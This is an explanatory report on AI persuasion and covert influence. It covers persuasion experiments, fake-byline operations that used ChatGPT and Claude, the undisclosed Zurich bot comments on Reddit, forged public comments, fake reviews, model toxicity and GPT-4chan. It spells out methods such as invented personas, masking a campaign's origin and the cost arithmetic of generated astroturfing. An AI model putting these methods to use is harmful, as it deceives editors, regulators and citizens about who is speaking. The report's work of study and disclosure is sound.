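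Another limit is that each participant heard only one side. In an election, a voter who talks to a chatbot supporting one candidate will also encounter advertisements, relatives and perhaps another chatbot supporting the other, so some of the effects should cancel out. This is least likely where only one side is organised. For example, few people campaign about a proposed change to a local planning rule, and few readers know much about it, so a series of generated letters might go unanswered.

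The studies are also not fully independent of one another. Kobi Hackenburg and Christopher Summerfield both worked on the *Levers* experiments, the contests with debaters and the study of writing assistance, all of which used paid participants and British issues. The American results matter partly because they come from other teams.

### Petitions, donations and the evidence from outside

Answering on a scale takes little effort, so two recent studies asked people to do something more. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models argued for real British petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants who wanted to sign had to go to a separate website and give their name and email address. The persuasive chats raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in a first experiment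 and 19.7 in a second, compared with chats about a neutral topic. The chats took seven minutes on average.

The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not gain the most signatures. Telling the chatbot to provide information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting people to sign. Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between the two effects, although they had only 15 conditions to compare in one experiment and eight in the other, too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Attitudes changed mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, while signatures came mainly from those who already did, so a campaign could gain many signatures even if its chatbot changed nobody's mind.

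In the other study, participants talked to either a model or a professional fundraiser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the model raised the average gift by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by about 7. However, the fundraisers had to type, and their experience may help them more in person. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Signing a petition and giving away part of a bonus are real actions, but they take little effort or money, and researchers had paid the participants to have the conversation.

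There is still little evidence beyond surveys. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, found little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread in the real world or more effective there than human efforts. AI companies that investigated influence operations using their models found few signs that people had shared the material widely. Only about 1 percent of the content flagged as misleading on social media was classified as AI-generated, though this figure is too low if machine-written posts go unrecognised.

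Some results point in the other direction. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that AI-written consumer complaints were 9 percentage points more likely to win compensation than human-written ones. The readers of those complaints were making real decisions with money at stake. *Generative propaganda* examined a state-backed disinformation site before and after it adopted AI tools, and found that the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects afterward. This is good evidence that production became easier, but it doesn't show that the site gained readers or changed more minds.

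*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* compares models with human communicators across studies, but it does not settle the question, and much of the variation in its results comes from differences in model, format and topic. Better field evidence will be hard to get because experimenting on people without their consent is ethically doubtful, as the response to a University of Zurich team's undisclosed AI comments on Reddit made clear.

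The case for concern rests mostly on cost and access. A campaign that could never have hired world-class debaters can now use a chatbot that is more persuasive than they are in text, at any hour, with anyone willing to chat. A 2-point shift among people who read the material could matter in a close vote, and labeling the material as AI-written does not reliably weaken its effect. The case for calm is that few people are willing to read it, its effects fade, and opponents have the same tools. On present evidence, the case for calm is stronger for a single column or post on a familiar issue, while the case for concern is stronger for chatbots that people already choose to consult.

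These experiments all measure how much a text or conversation changes people's opinions, so they leave out the harm from false bylines and invented letters, which can mislead people even when their arguments persuade no one.

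## How have invented authors been used to publish opinion?

The best-documented case is an operation from Iran that OpenAI disclosed on 8 October 2026 under the name Bogus Bylines. Between July 2025 and October 2026, online publications around the world ran almost 100 articles under the names of seven invented freelance writers. Mina (2026), in *Iran's Borrowed Faces*, puts the number of outlets at more than a dozen. The Washington Post counted at least 20, according to Сизов (2026), in *Іранські фейки, що створені ШІ, ативно публікуються в американських інтернет-виданнях*, a Ukrainian version of the newspaper's report.

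### Seven freelance writers

Most of the seven, among them "Ervin B. Hoskins", "Sophia Gonzalez" and "Michael Harrison", claimed to be American. One supposedly lived in New Zealand. They wrote about world politics and the Middle East, and they wrote much more in March 2026, after war broke out between Iran, Israel and the United States. Many of the articles focused on the war's effects on Americans.

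The operators instructed ChatGPT in Persian. They gave it English drafts and asked how well each met a particular publication's submission guidelines. The model suggested changes, and once the operators approved them, it wrote the email to the editor. It also wrote Harrison's professional biography, and OpenAI's image tools generated the portrait beside one of Hoskins's columns. It is less clear who wrote the first drafts. Mina describes a model that revised existing text, while Сизов describes the articles themselves as ChatGPT's work.

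People still chose the outlets, approved the edits and ran social media accounts for several of the writers. An editor who looked up Hoskins could have found earlier articles, a biography and profiles on X, Facebook, Instagram and Threads. These would have seemed to confirm one another, but they all came from the same operators.

David Adlerstein, publisher of the *Port St. Joe Star*, a weekly newspaper in a Florida county of about 15,000 people, received a Hoskins column on the cost of the war from PeaceVoice. He saw no need to check the author because PeaceVoice, a small organisation in Oregon, had sent the paper material for years. He seldom ran its columns because the area is strongly Republican, but he found this one thoughtful and free of attacks on President Trump. PeaceVoice said it had not known of the deception either, and it has since tightened its existing ban on AI-written submissions.

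Other outlets screened submissions less strictly. Hoskins's pieces on the American political site Daily Kos appeared in its community section, where users publish without prior staff review. Middle East Monitor, a site that supports the Palestinian cause, ran at least 21 articles under the false names. Both sites have removed the articles. Small political sites often depend on unpaid outside writers, which makes the problem hard to avoid. Antiwar.com, for instance, takes submissions from anyone who meets its standards, and *Antiwar.com’s Fight To Keep the Scourge of AI-Generated Articles Off Our Site* (Anzalone and Garris, 2026) describes the site's trouble with machine-written ones.

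Mina points out that none of this makes the arguments false. A column by "Hoskins" could contain a fair criticism of American policy, and a real American freelance writer may well have made the same one. But readers lost the chance to discount it. Someone weighing an argument against a war would probably want to know that it came from an organised operation in the country on the other side, and the byline attributed it to a fellow citizen with nothing to gain. *OpenAI Disrupts Iranian Operation Using AI to Impersonate Journalists, Spread Disinformation* (Stauffer, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the personas as serving "to launder geopolitical, conflict-related messaging".

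The deception also harms people who never read the articles. Markos Moulitsas, the founder of Daily Kos, said members of the site already accused one another of being bots just for disagreeing, and that an operation like this one makes the problem worse.

The same network posted comments on social media, with much less success. According to i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026), the comments cast Iran as a victim standing up to pressure, accused the United States of aggression and warned that Israel could not be relied on as an ally. The network also sent more than two dozen bursts of hostile replies in Persian to Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster based in Britain. According to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026), the comments usually drew a few likes, many of them from the operation's own accounts. The operators made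 their results look better in internal reports by counting the views of the posts they had commented under rather than the views of their comments, which OpenAI called misleading.

The Jerusalem Post's headline *OpenAI: Iran made fake journalists to send global media anti-US, Israel hoaxes* (2026) goes further than the evidence. OpenAI traced the accounts involved to Iran and thought the activity resembled that of a company running influence campaigns for hire, but it could not name the company or its client.

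The articles kept appearing for a time after the operators lost access to ChatGPT. Iran Journal reports that OpenAI had blocked all the accounts by August 2026, but the *Port St. Joe Star* published its Hoskins column on 22 September and the last known article came out in October. Editors may already have had some of these pieces. The operators may also have continued writing by hand or with another company's model.

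False bylines of this kind are older than chatbots. OpenAI compared the seven writers to "Alice Donovan", a journalist whom a Russian influence campaign invented in 2017. Large outlets have been deceived as well as small ones. In 2025 Business Insider and Wired both withdrew articles, probably AI-generated, by a "Margaux Blanchard" whose real identity nobody has established. Language models mostly add fluent English and the ability to keep revising a column for one editor after another. That used to require a good writer who was willing to lie.

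### Borrowed names and invented institutions

An operator can also attach opinions to real people. In August 2026, OpenAI banned a group of accounts that very likely originated in Russia and had been promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with a street address in Israel. The institute's website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts, along with scholars who had died before the institute began and an author who didn't know the site was using her name until Fortune (2026) called her for comment.

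OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) examined 36 of the Burke site's articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some credited to the wrong author. One article on migration was by three researchers, including Kate Hooper of the Migration Policy Institute in Washington. The site credited it to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food chemistry, and printed Howell's photograph.

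The borrowed scholarship made the institute's own material look respectable. That material included a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia and reports on Western countries that read more like polemics. One report compared France under Emmanuel Macron to a safe that someone had opened and was selling off in parts.

The operators used ChatGPT to write posts and comments advertising the site, mostly in English, and told it to remove any sign that the writers were Russian. One of them also had it write German posts for a Telegram channel called Lahme Ente ("lame duck"), which attacked Ukraine, the EU and the German government. ChatGPT did not write the articles or the reports. The most elaborate part of the deception, an institute with famous members and a long list of publications, needed hardly any generated text because it was easier to copy articles by real experts.

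The institute says it is a legitimate think tank. OpenAI found traces of a few real people in Israel who may have represented it at conferences and in article submissions, but could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia. In October, alongside Bogus Bylines, OpenAI reported another Russian operation that used "false front entities" to promote its line on the war in Ukraine. According to the Jerusalem Post, both campaigns used dubious methods to exaggerate their effectiveness.

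Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described cases that relied more on imitation. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, which Mina recounts, an operator linked to Iran gave Claude about 8,400 Telegram posts by an Iranian activist and told it to imitate the activist's writing. The operator then used the results in conversations with people who, Anthropic believes, did not know they were talking to an impersonator. Unlike the seven invented freelancers, the activist had a reputation to lose, as did anyone who confided in the impersonator.

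In other Iranian cases, organisations aligned with the state hid their role in producing political material. Mina found no evidence that these operations were connected, and some of the people behind them were political opponents. The Florida broadcaster WDBO reports nine influence cases, from Russia, Iran, Turkey, the Persian Gulf, South Asia, Africa and Europe. Some involved groups that set up hundreds of accounts that looked like those of ordinary people and used them to promote the same political view over a week.

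Foreign governments and their contractors are suspected of using invented authors, and so is Acutus, an anonymous American news site. It started on 29 December 2025 and published 94 articles without bylines in under four months, on subjects from Senate races to nuclear energy and AI policy. The newsletter Model Republic investigated after a "Michael Chen" wrote from the site's generic reporter address to request an interview, and concluded that Chen was almost certainly not a real person. The invented journalist was used to collect quotations from real people for articles that no reporter had written. The site's own AI reviewer marked 42 of the 94 articles as needing revision, but the site published them anyway.

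The trade publication Tom's Hardware reports that the investigation linked Acutus to OpenAI's political operation. The evidence is circumstantial. For example, X users had shared the site's articles only four times, and about half of those shares came from the president of one public relations firm. If the connection is real, it is awkward for OpenAI, which publishes much of what is known about other groups' false fronts.

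### The experiment on ChangeMyView

None of these cases shows whether the invented authors changed anyone's mind. A University of Zurich team tried to find out by inventing authors itself. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the team posted 1,783 machine-written comments on ChangeMyView, the Reddit debating forum that had earlier supplied training data for DYPLOC. If a comment there changes the view of the person who started the discussion, even partly, that person replies with a "delta", which the forum counts. The team's comments earned 137 deltas.

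Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part, and its rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. The team told the moderators only after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the members in April 2025. The accounts' invented identities included a male rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Each made-up biography was part of the argument, so a member who argued about sexual violence with the "victim" was weighing invented testimony.

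The team's draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), compares three versions of the system. The first received only the post and had a success rate of 17 percent. The second also received guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics that another model had made from the person's earlier posts, and its rate was 18 percent. The third, a model fine-tuned on comments that had previously earned deltas, had a rate of 9 percent. Personal information made almost no difference, which agrees with the small effect of tailoring in the *Levers* experiments. Training on the forum's winning comments seems to have lowered the success rate.

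The draft's widely repeated claim that the models were three to six times as persuasive as people is based on a human success rate of about 3 percent. The totals suggest a smaller advantage. If the models earned 137 deltas with 1,783 comments, they succeeded about 7.7 percent of the time, or roughly two and a half times the human rate. The draft's three rates for the models are all higher than 7.7 percent, so they cannot be shares of all the comments posted. A system that replies several times in one discussion, for example, will have a higher success rate per discussion than per comment. Measuring success per discussion is reasonable, but only if the human rate is calculated the same way.

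The choice of comparison group matters more than the arithmetic. The 3 percent figure is for ordinary commenters, including people who wrote two lines and never came back, while the team's system wrote a full argument every time. The draft also makes a harder comparison, with the forum's most successful debaters, and places the personalised version above 98 percent of them. That result is impressive, and it fits later contests in which models beat elite debaters.

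The comparison was still unequal, because the models could invent whatever life story suited the discussion, such as that of a trauma counsellor, while most human commenters argue as themselves. The team did not vary the invented identities at random, so its results cannot separate the effect of a good argument from the effect of a false personal story. A person willing to invent a life story might also have beaten the 3 percent.

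The draft notes that no member suggested the comments came from AI. However, the forum forbids members to accuse one another of using AI, which weakens this as evidence that nobody suspected it. A delta also does not show how long the change of view lasted, and people who post on ChangeMyView have already said they are open to persuasion.

The team argued that the question was important, that asking for consent would have ruined the test, and that a team member had read each comment before posting it. The moderators replied that other researchers had studied AI persuasion without experimenting on people who had not agreed to it. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment morally and legally wrong, and the team decided not to publish. The moderators had the stronger argument. The experiments with paid volunteers have since measured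 persuasion more precisely than the Zurich team could, with proper control groups. The Zurich team added a realistic setting, but did so by deceiving people about rape and racism.

### Getting in front of readers

Most influence operations lack the ready audience that ChangeMyView provides, and in May 2024, when OpenAI published its first set of cases, this looked like their main weakness. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for the company, told reporters that AI helped the operators produce more text and translate it better, but did not help them get it in front of people in a way that seems credible (Michigan Public, 2024).

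OpenAI rates these operations on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised and the Brookings Institution published in 2020. The scale measures how far material has spread beyond the accounts that the operators control.

| Category | How far the material has spread | Operations that OpenAI placed there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, with no pick-up by outsiders | |
| 2 | Several platforms with no pick-up, or one platform with some | Bogus Bylines (comments); Iranian websites on the 2024 US election |
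| 3 | Several platforms, with real users picking it up | International Burke Institute (lower end); Stop News |
| 4 | Mainstream media | Bogus Bylines (articles); Chinese-origin articles in Latin America |
| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent people repeat it | |
| 6 | It leads to a change of policy or a risk of violence | |

Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* noted that none of the first five operations rose above Category 2. Neither did an Iranian operation that OpenAI stopped in August 2024. It published articles about the US presidential campaign on its own websites, and OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) found no sign that the articles had reached a meaningful audience. Low ratings are still common. In June 2026, OpenAI reported a Chinese-origin campaign against American data centres and again found no meaningful spread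 beyond the campaign itself.

Bogus Bylines reached readers by placing its articles in outlets that already had an audience. One of these outlets had nearly two million followers on Facebook, 544,000 on Instagram and 355,000 on X, and some outlets promoted the articles on their own accounts. The operators could not have built such an audience for "Sophia Gonzalez". The comments they generated with the same model stayed in Category 2 while the articles reached Category 4, which clearly illustrates Nimmo's point.

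OpenAI had earlier found a Chinese-origin operation that placed long articles criticising the United States in Latin American media, and suspected the operators had paid for at least some of the space. Stop News, a Russian-linked operation, reached Category 3 largely through "information partners", real organisations that engaged with its material, though OpenAI could not establish how the operation had recruited them.

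A Category 4 rating, however, is based on where an article appeared, not on how many people read or believed it, and even a weekly in a county of 15,000 people can count as mainstream media. Follower counts are a poor substitute for readership, since most followers of a page never see any particular post. Nobody has published readership figures for the Bogus Bylines articles, and OpenAI could not measure engagement with the Latin American articles. If survey experiments on single texts are any guide, a column about a war that Americans were already arguing about would have shifted its readers' opinions by a few points at most, and only briefly.

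Some operators have instead built their own audience. CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, relies on pro-Russian influencers and self-styled journalists to spread its stories. The security company Recorded Future (2025) found that these stories regularly attracted a lot of engagement from real users. It also found that CopyCop had moved to open-weight models based on Meta's Llama 3, so no provider sees its requests.

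In *Generative propaganda*, Wack and colleagues (2025) found that DCWeekly, a site from this milieu, published more after it adopted AI. The site looked like a Washington newspaper and attributed its stories to journalists who did not exist. It had copied much of its text from other outlets before it began using a language model to rewrite such material. In a survey experiment with American readers, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the older ones.

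The study covers a single site and has no comparison site, so changes in the news or in the operators' plans might explain part of the increase. But the result on persuasiveness matters for Nimmo's argument. DCWeekly already had a network that spread its stories, so cheaper text was a real gain, though it would help an operation with no readers very little.

No one knows how many operations are in each position. OpenAI has exposed about 30 in two and a half years, and Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it has found, which makes them a poor sample of ordinary misuse. Each company can see only the use of its own models, so an operator who writes columns with a downloaded model, under a name that no editor checks, would appear in neither company's reports.

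## How has generated text been used to fake public support?

Faking public support takes thousands of believable names, rather than the one an invented columnist needs. In the largest known case, the people involved got the names without a language model.

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. US agencies usually have to invite public comments before changing a rule, and this proposal drew more than 22 million. Letitia James, New York's attorney general, concluded in *Fake Comments* (2021) that nearly 18 million were fake.

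There were fake comments on both sides. Broadband companies spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments for repeal. The campaign hired marketing firms to find people who would put their names to a comment, often in return for a gift card or a prize draw entry. Nearly all of the firms made up people's consent instead. James did not find that the broadband companies knew this, though they had ignored warning signs. On the other side, a 19-year-old college student filed 7.7 million comments for keeping the rules, under fake names generated by software.

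Putting someone's name to a letter without permission is identity fraud, whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. It is not fraud if a chatbot drafts a letter for a real person who reads it, agrees with it and sends it. When a set of comments looks suspicious, it helps to check separately whether the named people agreed to them and who or what wrote them.

Language models mainly help with a weakness of older campaigns, whose letters look alike. Some of the 2017 comments were already varied to hide this. In *More than a Million Pro-Repeal Net Neutrality Comments Were Likely Faked* (2017), the data scientist Jeff Kao identified 1.3 million comments that came from a single template with interchangeable phrases. A template with ten slots and four options for each can produce $4^{10}$ different letters, or just over a million. A search for exact duplicates would miss most such letters, but the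 phrases always came in the same order, and Kao found the comments by grouping those with similar content. A language model can write letters without a template, starting one with a child's asthma and the next with a heating bill, and making different arguments in each.

In 2019, Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on an Idaho Medicaid proposal and submitted them to a federal website, where they made up more than half of all the comments. People who tried to tell the generated comments from human ones did no better than chance. Weiss then withdrew the generated comments. Weiss described the experiment in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions*.

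### The 20,000 emails in Southern California

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted 7–5 against two rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters and set sales targets for electric ones. The agency had estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths. Before the vote it received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments.

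Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation from February 2026, traces the emails to CiviClick. The company advertised itself as "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign but did not answer when the newspaper asked who had paid for it. He is also a partner in a lobbying firm that works for the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules.

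The agency's staff also had doubts about the comments. One email thanked Wayne Nastri, the agency's executive officer, for opposing a rule that the agency had drafted. Several messages in different people's names came from the same CiviClick address. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that staff wrote to 172 of the people named on the comments to ask whether they knew about them. Of the five who replied, two said they had sent a comment and three said they knew nothing about it.

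The agency rightly decided that it could not draw a conclusion from five replies. Three out of five is 60 percent, but with so few replies the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 15 to 95 percent. That range also assumes that the five were typical of everyone on the list. People who have just discovered a forged letter may be more likely to reply than people who sent their own letter months ago and forgot about it.

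Later accounts were less careful. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of a bill on AI and public participation, quotes a letter from associations of cities and counties. The letter says that a consultant used AI to generate the emails and that "many" people told the agency they knew nothing about them, but only three people did so. The Los Angeles Times article says it is unclear how the campaign used AI, although the headline on the reprint calls the comments AI-generated.

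CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, has since denied using AI in this campaign, but confirmed that the company offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. The company also denies sending emails without consent. Clevinger had earlier said that the campaign contacted more than half a million people in the region, so it could have had 20,000 willing senders. The emails came through CiviClick, and three people denied sending theirs, but nobody has established how many others were forged or whether a language model wrote any of them.

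The effect on the vote is also uncertain. Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced it. Klink said they made "a massive difference", but a consultant has an obvious interest in claiming success. The board was under other pressure too. Klink counted almost 40 local governments among the opponents, and the Trump-appointed US attorney had warned the board to expect a legal challenge if it imposed bans or penalties on gas appliances.

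### The Bay Area and Washington State

The evidence of forgery is stronger for a smaller campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area. A coalition organised by the Bay Area Council, a business group, used a platform called Speak4 to email members of the regional air board about pollution rules. A watchdog group obtained 85 of the emails through a records request. The San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least ten used people's names without their consent, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates call for investigation into AI campaign that used residents identities* (2026). One of the ten, Anthony Clewis, said, "This was forged. I never wrote the letter."

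Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, goes further and treats none of the 85 emails as coming from concerned residents. Ten denials do not establish this for the other 75. Speak4 advertises its use of AI, but that is not evidence that AI wrote these emails. Green also reports that Chevron gave the Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The emails were already in the news by then, so the payment does not show that Chevron funded them. The air district's staff did recommend a one-year delay to a rule phasing out gas water heaters, and the Council claimed this as a victory.

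California's legislature responded with a law that the governor signed on 30 September 2026. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), prohibits knowingly using AI to make it look as though a real person has contacted a government agency. People may still use AI for their own comments if they don't send many more than a person ordinarily would. The offence covers only forgery with AI, so it would not apply to the marketing firms of 2017. In a case like CiviClick's, a prosecutor would first have to prove that AI was involved. Oakland Privacy, which opposed the bill, objected that agencies would have to investigate commenters to find out, even though people may comment at local meetings in California under an alias.

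The Washington State case involved hardly any text. In February 2026 the legislature was considering a 9.9 percent tax on personal income above $1 million a year. Before a hearing, people there can register for or against a bill online with a few clicks. More than 100,000 entries opposed the tax before its House hearing, and fewer than 10,000 supported it or took another position, according to KUOW's *Supporters claim fraudulent sign-ins made Washington's proposed 'millionaire's tax' look unpopular*.

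Some of the entries were certainly false. Victoria Hunt, a state senator who co-sponsored the bill, found that someone had registered her as an opponent. According to the Everett Post, House Finance Committee chair April Berg told the hearing that an initial review had found over 19,000 duplicate records and over 200 people whose names had appeared without their knowledge. In a statement, Washington House Democrats (2026) described "potentially tens of thousands" of fraudulent or duplicate entries.

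The higher counts come from Invest in Washington Now, a group that campaigned for the tax. The group alleges in The Stranger's *Uh Oh, Someone Might Be Doing Fraud* that there were 37,824 duplicate names across the House and Senate hearings. Unmitigated Risk's *The Data Doesn’t Support the Narrative* (2026) objects that the group examined only the entries opposing the tax, so its count cannot show whether entries supporting the tax had the same problem. Duplicates can also occur when two people share a name or one person clicks twice.

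There is less support for the claim that AI was responsible. *Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments* (Wilson, 2026) describes the campaign as apparently the first driven by an AI-backed system. Democrats had already blamed bots for the opposition at the earlier Senate hearing. FOX 13 Seattle's *WA lawmakers review duplicate sign-ons on millionaires tax bill* reports that the Senate's Republican leader, John Braun, rejected that in a February newsletter, writing that the legislature blocks bots. A program may well have filled in the forms, but a list of names for and against contains no text that a language model would be needed to write. Even if all 19,000 duplicates were fraudulent entries against the tax, more than 80,000 opposing entries would remain, at least eight times the number supporting it.

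### How many comments does a machine write?

The Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, checked every comment in two recent FCC proceedings, one on replacing old telephone networks and the other on satellite licensing. It used Pangram, a detector that estimates from a text alone whether a machine wrote it. Scott Wallsten, the institute's president, had Claude write up the results in *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*. Pangram classified 131 of the 144 comments as fully human and only two as fully AI-generated.

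The other 11 contained some sign of AI. In a filing from the satellite company Embratel, the opening sections on the company and its main legal concerns scored 4 percent or less for AI, while most of the later sections on technical rules scored above 50 percent. The legal team seems to have used a model for the routine parts, which misleads nobody about whose views the filing presents.

These results give some reason to doubt that machine-written comments are already everywhere. But most of the 144 comments came from companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations that file under their own names and have lawyers to write for them. As the institute notes, astroturfing is more likely where comments are supposed to come from thousands of ordinary people. Detectors also make mistakes, so the count of two fully AI-generated comments is an estimate.

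### When drafting by machine pays

In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023), Micah Musser asked how good a model has to be before a propagandist saves money by using one. Suppose a worker can write five posts an hour, or check 25 machine-written drafts. Writing a post takes 12 minutes and checking a draft takes 2.4. If a share $p$ of the drafts is usable, the worker has to check $1/p$ drafts on average to get one good post. Leaving aside the model's own fee, the machine saves labour when

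$$\frac{1}{25p} < \frac{1}{5}, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \frac{5}{25} = 0.2.$$

If 20 percent of a model's drafts are usable, the worker checks five drafts for each usable post, which takes 12 minutes, the same as writing the post by hand. If 80 percent are usable, it takes three minutes. Musser estimates that a model starts to save money when roughly 25 percent of its drafts are usable, and that it can cut the cost of producing the content by about 70 percent at most. Current models far exceed that 25 percent rate for short posts and letters.

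For fake public comments, however, writing may never have been the main expense. The broadband campaign paid about 50 cents per comment, mostly to find names, because it could reuse the text. Someone paid $15 an hour to write five original letters an hour would cost $3 a letter, six times as much. A language model removes most of that extra cost, so a campaign can get original letters for little more than the price of copies, though it still needs names that will pass a check.

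Easier drafting also helps people who are entitled to comment. In Britain, a couple who had spent hundreds of hours fighting a planning application near their home in Kent built Objector, a service that writes planning objections in minutes. Planning offices may struggle with the extra letters, but the letters come from people who do oppose the applications.

Generated letters can get an official's attention. *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023) describes a 2020 experiment in which Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 US state legislators. Students had written some of the letters and GPT-3 the others, and the researchers assigned them at random. The reply rate for GPT-3's letters was less than two percentage points lower than for the students'. Newer models write much better, so the gap has probably narrowed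 or disappeared. But the experiment counted only replies, which are weak evidence that a letter would change a legislator's vote.

### Fake reviews

Shoppers rarely read hundreds of reviews, so they rely heavily on the average rating and the number of reviews. In *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* (2016), the economist Michael Luca estimated that an extra star on the review site Yelp raised a restaurant's revenue by 5 to 9 percent, an effect driven by independent restaurants. Businesses therefore have a financial incentive to post reviews from invented customers, and a language model can write a different story for each one.

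Since October 2024, a US Federal Trade Commission rule has prohibited businesses from writing, buying or selling reviews by people who do not exist or who never used the product. A knowing violation can cost more than $50,000. The rule applies equally to fake reviews written by AI and by people. This is a better design than California's ban on forged comments, because nobody has to prove which tool the forger used. The Commission's case against Rytr, an AI writing service, raised the question of whether a toolmaker is responsible for its users' fake reviews.

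### Do agencies count letters?

Some people worry less about fake comments because agencies are supposed to weigh arguments, not count how many people make them. The law broadly requires this for federal rules. An agency must consider the relevant points and answer the significant ones, and repeating a weak argument does not make it stronger. On this view, the 18 million fake comments should have made no difference to the FCC, which repealed the net neutrality rules in December 2017.

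In New Mexico, the state's environment department is considering an air quality permit for Project Jupiter, a data centre for Oracle and OpenAI, and the amount of public interest affects how it handles the application. After residents complained that their names had appeared on letters of support, Attorney General Raúl Torrez had all 17,419 comments analysed. Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments*, reports that about 60 percent were copies of the same letter in favour of the project, sent from some 9,000 internet addresses. Another 4,700 comments, most of them against the permit, came from 17 addresses. One computer had sent 22 comments in the names of public officials, local governments and organisations.

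Torrez did not allege that AI had written any of the suspect comments, and said the analysis did not establish who was responsible. But he asked the department to set them aside and get a ruling on whether they could count towards "significant public interest". Such a ruling is needed because letters can count as evidence of public interest, as well as for their arguments.

The number of comments can also matter where the law gives it no weight. Jane Patton, a campaigner against the fossil fuel industry, argues in E&E News' *Inside the oil industry’s efforts to sway regulatory comment periods* that organised letters of support give regulators political cover for decisions they already favour. Federal agencies are also starting to sort comments by position. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention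 uses an AI tool to classify each commenter as supporting, opposing or neutral on a proposed rule. Officials can then see how many commenters take each position, even if they are free to ignore the count.

An agency that weighs only arguments may find generated letters harder to handle than form letters. It can answer 10,000 copies of one letter with a single reply, but it has to read all of 10,000 different letters because any one might contain a point it is obliged to address. Some comments are also evidence. If a nurse writes that a proposed rule would close the only clinic in a county, it matters whether the nurse and the clinic exist.

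## Can these systems mass-produce hateful opinion, and what limits it?

Fake letters to an agency are usually polite because abuse would hurt the cause, but language models can write insults and threats just as easily.

Researchers use several terms for such text. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) gave its survey participants a common distinction between hate speech, which expresses hatred of a group or person because of an attribute such as race, religion or sexual orientation, and offensive language, which contains offensive terms but targets no group. "Toxicity" is broader than either. Perspective API, a free Google tool that scores comments, defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion.

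### Hate that nobody requested

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) tested what five early models, including GPT-2, GPT-3 and CTRL, wrote without a prompt. The Perspective classifier estimated the probability that each text was toxic. Every model produced at least one text scoring above 0.5 within 100 texts, and most produced one above 0.9 within 1,000.

The team then took 100,000 sentences from the web, cut each one in half and had the models continue the first half 25 times. When the first half was harmless, at least one of GPT-2's 25 continuations was still toxic for 48 percent of the prompts. If every prompt carried the same risk, that would be about one toxic continuation in 40. A service with millions of users would produce them all day, even though a single user might rarely see one. Some of the harmless prompts that led every model to write toxic text ended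 in an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of".

The models had learned this from their training data. GPT-2's training data came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. OpenAI had excluded a list of offensive forums, but Perspective still rated 4.3 percent of the documents toxic. At least 40,000 documents had also appeared on The_Donald, a forum Reddit had put behind a warning, and 4,000 on WhiteRights, which Reddit had banned.

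Chat models now rarely produce hateful opinion unless the prompt is itself toxic. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some instruction-tuned open models had a toxicity probability below 5 percent on harmless prompts. On toxic prompts, the probability was above 98 percent for Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1.

### Hate on purpose

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a YouTube channel, set out to build a hateful model. He fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight model, on about 134.5 million posts from the "Politically Incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* GPT-J and the collection of posts were both already public.

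Kilcher called the result GPT-4chan and released bots running it on the same board. The Gradient reports that they wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days, about half of them within 24 hours. The posts included racial slurs and contributions to antisemitic threads. Users worked out that they were dealing with a bot because of the volume of posts all over the board.

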